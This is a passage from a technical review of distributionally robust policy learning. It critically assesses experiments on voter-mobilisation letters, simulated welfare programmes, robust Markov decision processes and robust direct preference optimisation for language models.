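The robust trees have lower losses in the bad cities at every radius, as intended, and their mean losses are about the same as the ordinary tree's. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the mean loss is lower than the ordinary tree's at a suitable radius such as 0.1, but the difference is 0.0072 and the standard error of each mean is about 0.010. A city-by-city comparison could be more precise, since all the methods face the same cities, but the study does not report one. Picking 0.1 after seeing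 the test results also biases the comparison in the robust method's favor. At 0.2, the radius suggested by the estimated divergences, the mean loss is slightly higher than the ordinary tree's.

The improvement in the bad cities is larger, but some of it probably comes from how the researchers estimated the losses. They used inverse-propensity weighting, which is much noisier for letters than for Nothing, because only one voter in nine got any particular letter and more than half got none. In a city of average size, with about 1,780 voters, the standard error is about 0.015 for a policy that mails nobody and 0.034 for one that sends everyone the Neighbors letter. In a city with 200 voters, the standard errors are 0.043 and 0.103. The estimated losses of a tree that sends fewer letters will therefore vary less between cities and have milder extremes, even if its true losses vary just as much.

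The robust trees assign fewer letters as the radius grows. The example tree that Blanchet and colleagues print for $\delta = 0.4$ assigns Nothing to almost everyone, since its exceptions concern people born in 1917 or earlier and unusually large households. If that tree is typical, the last row of the table shows roughly what happens when nobody gets a letter. The mean loss in that row differs from the ordinary tree's by 0.0003, so the ordinary tree's targeting seems to have gained almost nothing in new cities.

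### Why the cautious rule sends no letters

Blanchet and colleagues explain the choice by noting that the action Nothing has the smallest variation in reward. The worst-case loss for each action shows more precisely what happens at 0.4. The table is calculated on the assumption that turnout under each action exactly equals its cost.

| Radius δ | Nothing | Neighbors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
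| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.187 | 0.205 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.279 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.328 | 0.041 |
| 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.363 | 0.063 |

Under Nothing, turnout is 30%, so 70% of people have the largest loss. Concentrating the population on them takes a divergence of only $\log(1/0.7) \approx 0.357$. At $\delta = 0.4$, the worst case is therefore that nobody votes, and the loss is the cost of 0.30. For the Neighbors letter, worst-case turnout is below 2%. The letters' benefits have almost disappeared from the objective while their costs remain, so the cheapest action has the lowest worst-case loss.

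The radius affects the decision here even though the outcome is binary, because the actions have different fixed costs. The usual equivalence between robust and ordinary rankings for 0/1 losses therefore does not apply.

The same figures give a rough check on the radius. If the tree for $\delta = 0.4$ represents sending no letters, its highest estimated loss in any city was 0.231. This is above the worst-case loss of 0.187 at a radius of 0.1 but below the 0.250 at a radius of 0.2, so the larger radius would have covered all 101 cities. But the 95th percentile of the cities' estimated losses was only 0.068. A radius of 0.2 therefore bases the level of caution on one extreme city, whose estimate may be mostly noise.

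Blanchet and colleagues also find that the ordinary value of the robust trees in this study is almost constant for radii from 0 to 0.4, as one would expect when the costs make the actions nearly equal on average. In a programme where one action is clearly better on average but riskier, the same increase in radius could lower ordinary value substantially.

### Simulated welfare counties

In the welfare-to-work experiment, Mandal creates a much larger shift by deliberately reversing the effect of schooling between the training and test counties. The three training counties have 400 simulated people each, and the three test counties have 1,500 each. Caseworkers assign about half the people to job training, and the probability of assignment rises by two percentage points for each year of schooling.

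The policies are decision trees with two levels of splits. Mandal compares an ordinary learner with robust ones, averaging over 12 random seeds. The robust learners use a radius of 0.4 for KL and chi-squared, or the worst-off 30% for CVaR. Mandal plots the results without printing the numbers. According to Mandal, the KL and CVaR versions did better than the ordinary learner in the training counties, and the CVaR version did significantly better in test counties such as Alameda and Butte.

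The coefficients Mandal lists let us calculate what different rules would achieve. The table gives approximate changes in the probability of being out of work relative to taking the opposite action for everyone, so negative numbers are good.

| Rule | Riverside (training) | Alameda (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Train people with more than 11 years of schooling | −0.21 | +0.11 |
| Train everyone | −0.12 | −0.03 |

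The schooling rule is nearly optimal in Riverside but does badly in Alameda. Solving Mandal's robust objective exactly would still give a very similar rule, because only the covariates can shift and a single split on schooling gives nearly everyone the better action. The gains in Alameda therefore cannot come from the protection described by the theory.

The robust methods' better results in Alameda could come from imperfect learning. With only 1,200 training records, a method that follows schooling less closely, or that trains more people overall, would do better there by accident. The noisy scores in Mandal's algorithm might have this effect, because they make the worst case harsher than the stated objective. The results in the training counties also suggest that estimation matters. An ordinary learner minimises average loss on the training population, so with enough data no other method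 using the same trees could have a lower average loss there. If the robust versions did better in those counties, the ordinary learner must have been some way from its optimum.

The confidence intervals cover the randomness in drawing people from fixed counties but not the choice of counties. Every test county has its schooling effect reversed by design. A second experiment that strengthened the effect instead would favor rules that follow schooling closely.

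### A robust method that did not help

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a less favourable result for standard robust training. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using census data on 47,621 people. The researchers gave every level of education equal weight in the training set and kept the original mix in the test set, which creates a pure covariate shift.

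Both ordinary and standard robust training performed very poorly. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 0.55 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.08. For both methods, the gap between the best and worst groups exceeded 0.9. The proposed method, which allows for uncertainty about the distribution within each group, did better than all the baselines.

This is weak evidence against the standard method. The researchers had a rival method to promote, and the baselines look suspiciously bad. Without any shift, Hu and colleagues' ordinary linear classifier misclassified only about 15% of people in the same data set. A change in the education mix alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the tuning of the baselines or how results were averaged over groups may be partly responsible. The shift is also artificial, and the task is prediction from complete labels, which avoids the problem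 of missing outcomes in logged decisions.

### What a more informative test would need

Of the experiments in this section, only the Michigan study tests policies under shifts that the researchers did not create. It covers one election in one state, and its strongest results concern a few bad cities and depend on noisy estimates. Wang and colleagues also used real outcomes in their French comparison, but they computed the worst cases from the same experiment.

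Mandal names validation on real data from several sites as an important next step. Such a test would be more convincing if the analyst fixed the radius from earlier sites before looking at the new ones. It should also compare the robust learner with an ordinary one that uses the same weights, scores and tree search, so that only robustness differs, and with a policy that gives everyone the safest action. In Michigan, that last comparison would have shown whether the robust trees assigned letters well or simply assigned fewer of them. Reporting the difference between methods at each site, with its standard error, would show whether a gain in the worst sites is larger than the measurement noise.

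## Decisions over many steps, and language models trained on preferences

The policies so far choose one action per person. A clinic that adjusts treatment every month has a harder problem, because this month's choice affects the patient's condition next month. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state $s$, the policy picks an action $a$, and the system moves to a new state $S'$ with distribution $P_{s,a}$, incurring a loss $\ell(s,a,S')$. The policy should minimise the expected total loss, with the loss at each later step discounted by another factor of $\gamma$, which is below 1.

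In the robust version, an adversary replaces $P_{s,a}$ at every step with the worst distribution within a KL radius $\delta$. The lowest worst-case total from each state, $V(s)$, satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \min_a\;\sup_{KL(Q\|P_{s,a})\le\delta}E_{S'\sim Q}\big[\ell(s,a,S')+\gamma V(S')\big].$$

The inner problem is a one-step worst case whose loss is this step's loss plus the discounted future, so the KL dual applies:

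$$V(s) = \min_a\;\inf_{\alpha\ge0}\left\{\alpha\log E_{P_{s,a}}\Big[e^{(\ell(s,a,S')+\gamma V(S'))/\alpha}\Big]+\alpha\delta\right\}.$$

A program can start from any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

### One robust backup

A backup is one application of the equation to one state. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a patient next month will be either well, with a future loss of 2, or ill, with a future loss of 10. Doing nothing has no immediate loss but leaves a 10% chance of illness. A preventive treatment has an immediate loss of 1 and guarantees that the patient stays well.

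The ordinary backup gives a loss of $0.9\,(0.1\times10+0.9\times2) = 2.52$ for doing nothing and $1+0.9\times2 = 2.8$ for the treatment, so the clinic does nothing. At $\delta = 0.1$, where $\alpha\approx6.34$, the worst-case chance of illness without treatment is 25.7%, and the loss from doing nothing rises to 3.65. The treatment's loss stays at 2.8 because its outcome is certain and a KL ball cannot change it, so the robust choice is to treat.

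### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation assumes that the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, a property called $(s,a)$-rectangularity. Its choice in one state then doesn't limit its choices in another, so the single number $V(S')$ is the only information about the future needed at the current step. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* that the problem is in general NP-hard without such an assumption. They also construct a problem in which the best policy for the training environment does worse in the worst case than choosing actions at random.

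The drawback is that the limit on the adversary resets at every step. Suppose a patient has an independent 10% chance of relapse each month, and the loss is the number of relapses in a year. The expected loss is 1.2. With a radius of 0.1 every month, the worst case is $12\times0.257\approx3.08$. With a single radius of 0.1 for the whole year, the chain rule limits the divergence to an average of 0.0083 a month, and the worst case is 1.69. The gap widens over time because the worst-case increase in relapses grows in proportion to the number of months under monthly limits, but only with its square root under a single limit.

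A single limit does not always make the problem intractable. If it restricts the KL divergence between distributions of whole paths, and losses are undiscounted over a fixed number of steps, the dual contains the average of $e^{(\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots)/\alpha}$. The exponential of a sum is a product, so for each $\alpha$ a program can work backwards from the last step:

$$W(s) = \min_a E_{P_{s,a}}\big[e^{\ell(s,a,S')/\alpha}\,W(S')\big].$$

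This is Howard and Matheson's risk-averse objective. An outer search over $\alpha$ then minimises the dual at the chosen radius.

### One budget for all the actions in a state

In an $s$-rectangular set, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in that state can be linked. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) motivates this with the example of a shop that orders stock. Customers do not know how much the shop has ordered, yet an $(s,a)$-rectangular adversary may pair large orders with low demand and small orders with high demand.

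However, the set they analyse does not require demand to be the same for every order. It only limits the sum of the divergences over the actions in a state to $|A|\delta$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Any adversary that stays within $\delta$ for each action also satisfies this limit, so at the same $\delta$ their set is at least as pessimistic as the $(s,a)$-rectangular one.

For a policy that takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, the dual again has one unknown:

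$$\inf_{\alpha\ge0}\left\{\alpha|A|\delta+\sum_a\alpha\log E_{P_{s,a}}\Big[e^{\pi(a\mid s)\,(\ell(s,a,S')+\gamma V(S'))/\alpha}\Big]\right\}.$$

The shared budget can make randomising worthwhile. Suppose the clinic can choose between two free drugs, each with a 10% chance of illness and the same future losses as before. If it always prescribes the first drug, the adversary uses the full budget of 0.2 on that drug, and the loss is 4.19. If it tosses a fair coin, the adversary's best choice is to use 0.1 on each drug, and the loss is 3.65. With an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

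### How many simulated transitions

Li and colleagues assume a simulator that can draw $n$ next states for every state and action. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive transition probability and $|S|$ the number of states. For losses between 0 and 1 and large enough $n$, the robust regret is with 95% confidence at most

$$\frac{18}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{n\,p_{\min}}}\sqrt{\log\big(80\,|S|^2|A|\big)}.$$

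One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the size of the total loss and the other from one-step errors that accumulate. Up to logarithms, the total number of simulated transitions needed for a regret of $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,p_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99, which makes the effective horizon ten times as long, multiplies the bound by 10,000. Reducing $p_{\min}$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 10. As in one-step problems, the bound depends on $p_{\min}$ because the KL worst case depends heavily on rare outcomes. The bound does not depend on the radius, whereas an earlier KL bound by Yang and colleagues grows without limit as the radius shrinks and contains the squares of $|S|$ and $|A|$.

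"Near-optimal" in the title refers to the dependence on the numbers of states and actions and on $\varepsilon$. For comparison, Li and colleagues use a lower bound that is for chi-squared sets and grows no faster than $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$, so the true dependence on the horizon is still open.

The test problem has 16 stock levels, six order sizes, a smallest demand probability of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. With losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a regret of at most 1, a tenth of the largest possible total loss, only if there are about 380 million simulated transitions for each state and action. In the experiment, the estimation error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, consistent with the theory. The researchers did not test whether the robust policy performs better than a non-robust one when demand changes. The result does not cover logged decisions, where an earlier decision-maker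 determined which states and actions appear in the data.

### A limit on the environment and a penalty on the policy

Many sequential methods use KL divergence for a different purpose, to keep the new policy close to an existing one. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, combine such a penalty with a robust environment. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy and $Q(s,a)$ the worst-case total loss after taking action $a$. At each state, the policy minimises

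$$E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\frac1\eta\,KL\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

and the solution is $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta Q(s,a)}$.

The formula is an exponential tilt with the opposite sign from the adversary's, so it shifts probability towards actions with low losses, whereas the adversary shifts it towards next states with high losses. Suppose the reference policy gives the preventive treatment to half the patients and $\eta = 1$. With robust losses of 3.65 without treatment and 2.8 with it, the new policy treats 70% of patients. If there is no adversary, the losses are 2.52 and 2.8, and the new policy treats only 43%. The policy penalty prevents large departures from current practice, but it does not account for the possibility that illness is more likely than estimated.

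Gu and colleagues use total variation distance instead of KL for the environment, which can reverse the decision. A total variation radius of 0.1 lets the adversary add 10 percentage points to the probability of any state, including one that was impossible before. Doing nothing then has a loss of 3.24, compared with 3.52 for the preventive treatment, so the robust choice is to do nothing. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), includes Wasserstein balls, which also allow new states.

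Gu and colleagues' method learns by interacting with the training environment and needs no simulator. Its average regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is of order $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$ if every next-state distribution is a mixture of $d$ unknown distributions with known weights. They tested it on a simulated environment with this structure.

### Direct preference optimisation

Developers train language models on human preferences, but the people who later use a model may have different preferences or ask different questions. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training record contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The model $\pi$ is a policy whose actions are responses, and its loss on a record is

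$$L = \log\big(1+e^{-m}\big),\qquad m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

The margin $m$ measures how much further the model has moved towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Ordinary DPO comes from reward maximisation with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ on the policy, but it has no uncertainty set for the data. One record is enough to compute the loss of every candidate model, so a robust version needs no propensity weights.

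Researchers disagree about which parts of the data should vary in the worst case. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, by Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), puts one ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation ball to address shifts in the prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets only the preference labels vary. It argues that more data reduces the uncertainty about prompts and responses but not the noise in human judgement, though this argument covers only sampling error and not a shift in the prompts.

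A KL ball around the labels alone gives no protection if each pair of responses has only one recorded label, just as it gives none when each covariate value has only one outcome. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* avoids this problem by assuming that the analyst has an estimated probability for each preference.

### A reweighted loss with a fixed α

The KL version of Xu and colleagues, KLDPO, replaces the average DPO loss with a weighted one:

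$$\sum_i\hat w_iL_i,\qquad \hat w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_je^{L_j/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ replaces $\alpha$. The algorithm fixes $\tau$ in advance, so the corresponding radius changes with the losses during training. If the program treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, this is the tilted training of Li, Beirami and colleagues.

The values of $\tau$ are small. At $\tau = 0.005$, a record whose loss is 0.02 higher than another's gets about 55 times the weight. If a program computes the weights within small batches, each step trains on little more than the record with the highest loss in the batch, and a mislabelled pair often has the highest loss.

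For a simple class of models, Xu and colleagues state that the error in the fitted parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. A large constant makes this result uninformative at the values of $\tau$ they use. The bound on the squared error contains the factor $\sqrt{e^{L_{\max}/\alpha}}$, and since the loss is $\log2$ before training starts, this factor is at least $10^{30}$ at $\alpha = 0.005$. The proof for their Wasserstein version, WDPO, also has a gap, because it takes an error bound that holds for parameters fixed in advance and applies it to parameters chosen from the same data. They describe the KL analysis as closely parallel.

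Two of their experiments change the preferences directly. In one, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mixed two reward functions, for anger and fear, and then changed the mixture. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the mixture moved away, while both robust versions stayed stable. In the other, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five objectives. Both robust versions scored higher than DPO on all five. Some of those objectives were used in training, so protection against shift may not explain the whole gain.

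The largest models appear only in a third experiment, which used general benchmarks. The table gives scores for three of the six tests. Scores on the other three differ by at most 0.04.

| Llama model | Method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 1 billion | KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
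| 3 billion | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The gains in instruction following are large, but the 8-billion model trained with ordinary DPO is worse at mathematics than the 1-billion model, which suggests that DPO training damaged it. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same 8-billion model with ordinary DPO on preferences from the same reward model. It scored 0.75 on instruction following and 0.20 on mathematics, close to the KLDPO scores in the table. The two training procedures differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of KLDPO's advantage at this size may come from a weak baseline.

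### Separate radii for preference data

Jian and Yang set separate limits for the mix of user groups, the prompts and the labels. They use Wasserstein distances, which allow a recorded label to flip. Flipping a label changes the loss from $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to $\log(1+e^m)$, an increase of exactly $m$. If the adversary may flip a share $r$ of the labels, the worst-case loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big)+r\max(m,0).$$

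For $r$ below one half, the loss is lowest at $m = \log\{(1-r)/r\}$. With $r = 0.05$ this margin is 2.94, so training stops raising the probability of the recorded preference once it reaches 95%. KLDPO handles doubtful labels very differently, since it gives more weight to the records that the model fits worst.

Jian and Yang tested a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters under simulated shifts in groups, prompts and preferences together. TPO predicted 85.3% of preferences correctly, compared with 84.2% for WDPO and 82.6% for DPO. In the worst group, TPO predicted 79.9% correctly, WDPO 78.8% and DPO 76.4%. TPO's advantage over DPO in that group was 3.5 percentage points under these shifts and 7.3 points without any shift, so part of it comes from fitting the training groups more evenly.

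On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, WDPO had lower average accuracy than ordinary DPO in all five test settings, for example 86.7% versus 87.4% under the combined shift. Jian and Yang did not include KLDPO in these tests, so the results are not an independent check of the KL method.

Both Xu and colleagues and Jian and Yang used reward models to generate the preferences in their experiments, and neither group trained a model on one population of people and evaluated it on another. They tested controlled shifts on GPT-2 and on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. For models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the evidence consists of general benchmark scores, which do not measure how well a model serves people whose preferences differ from those in its training data.
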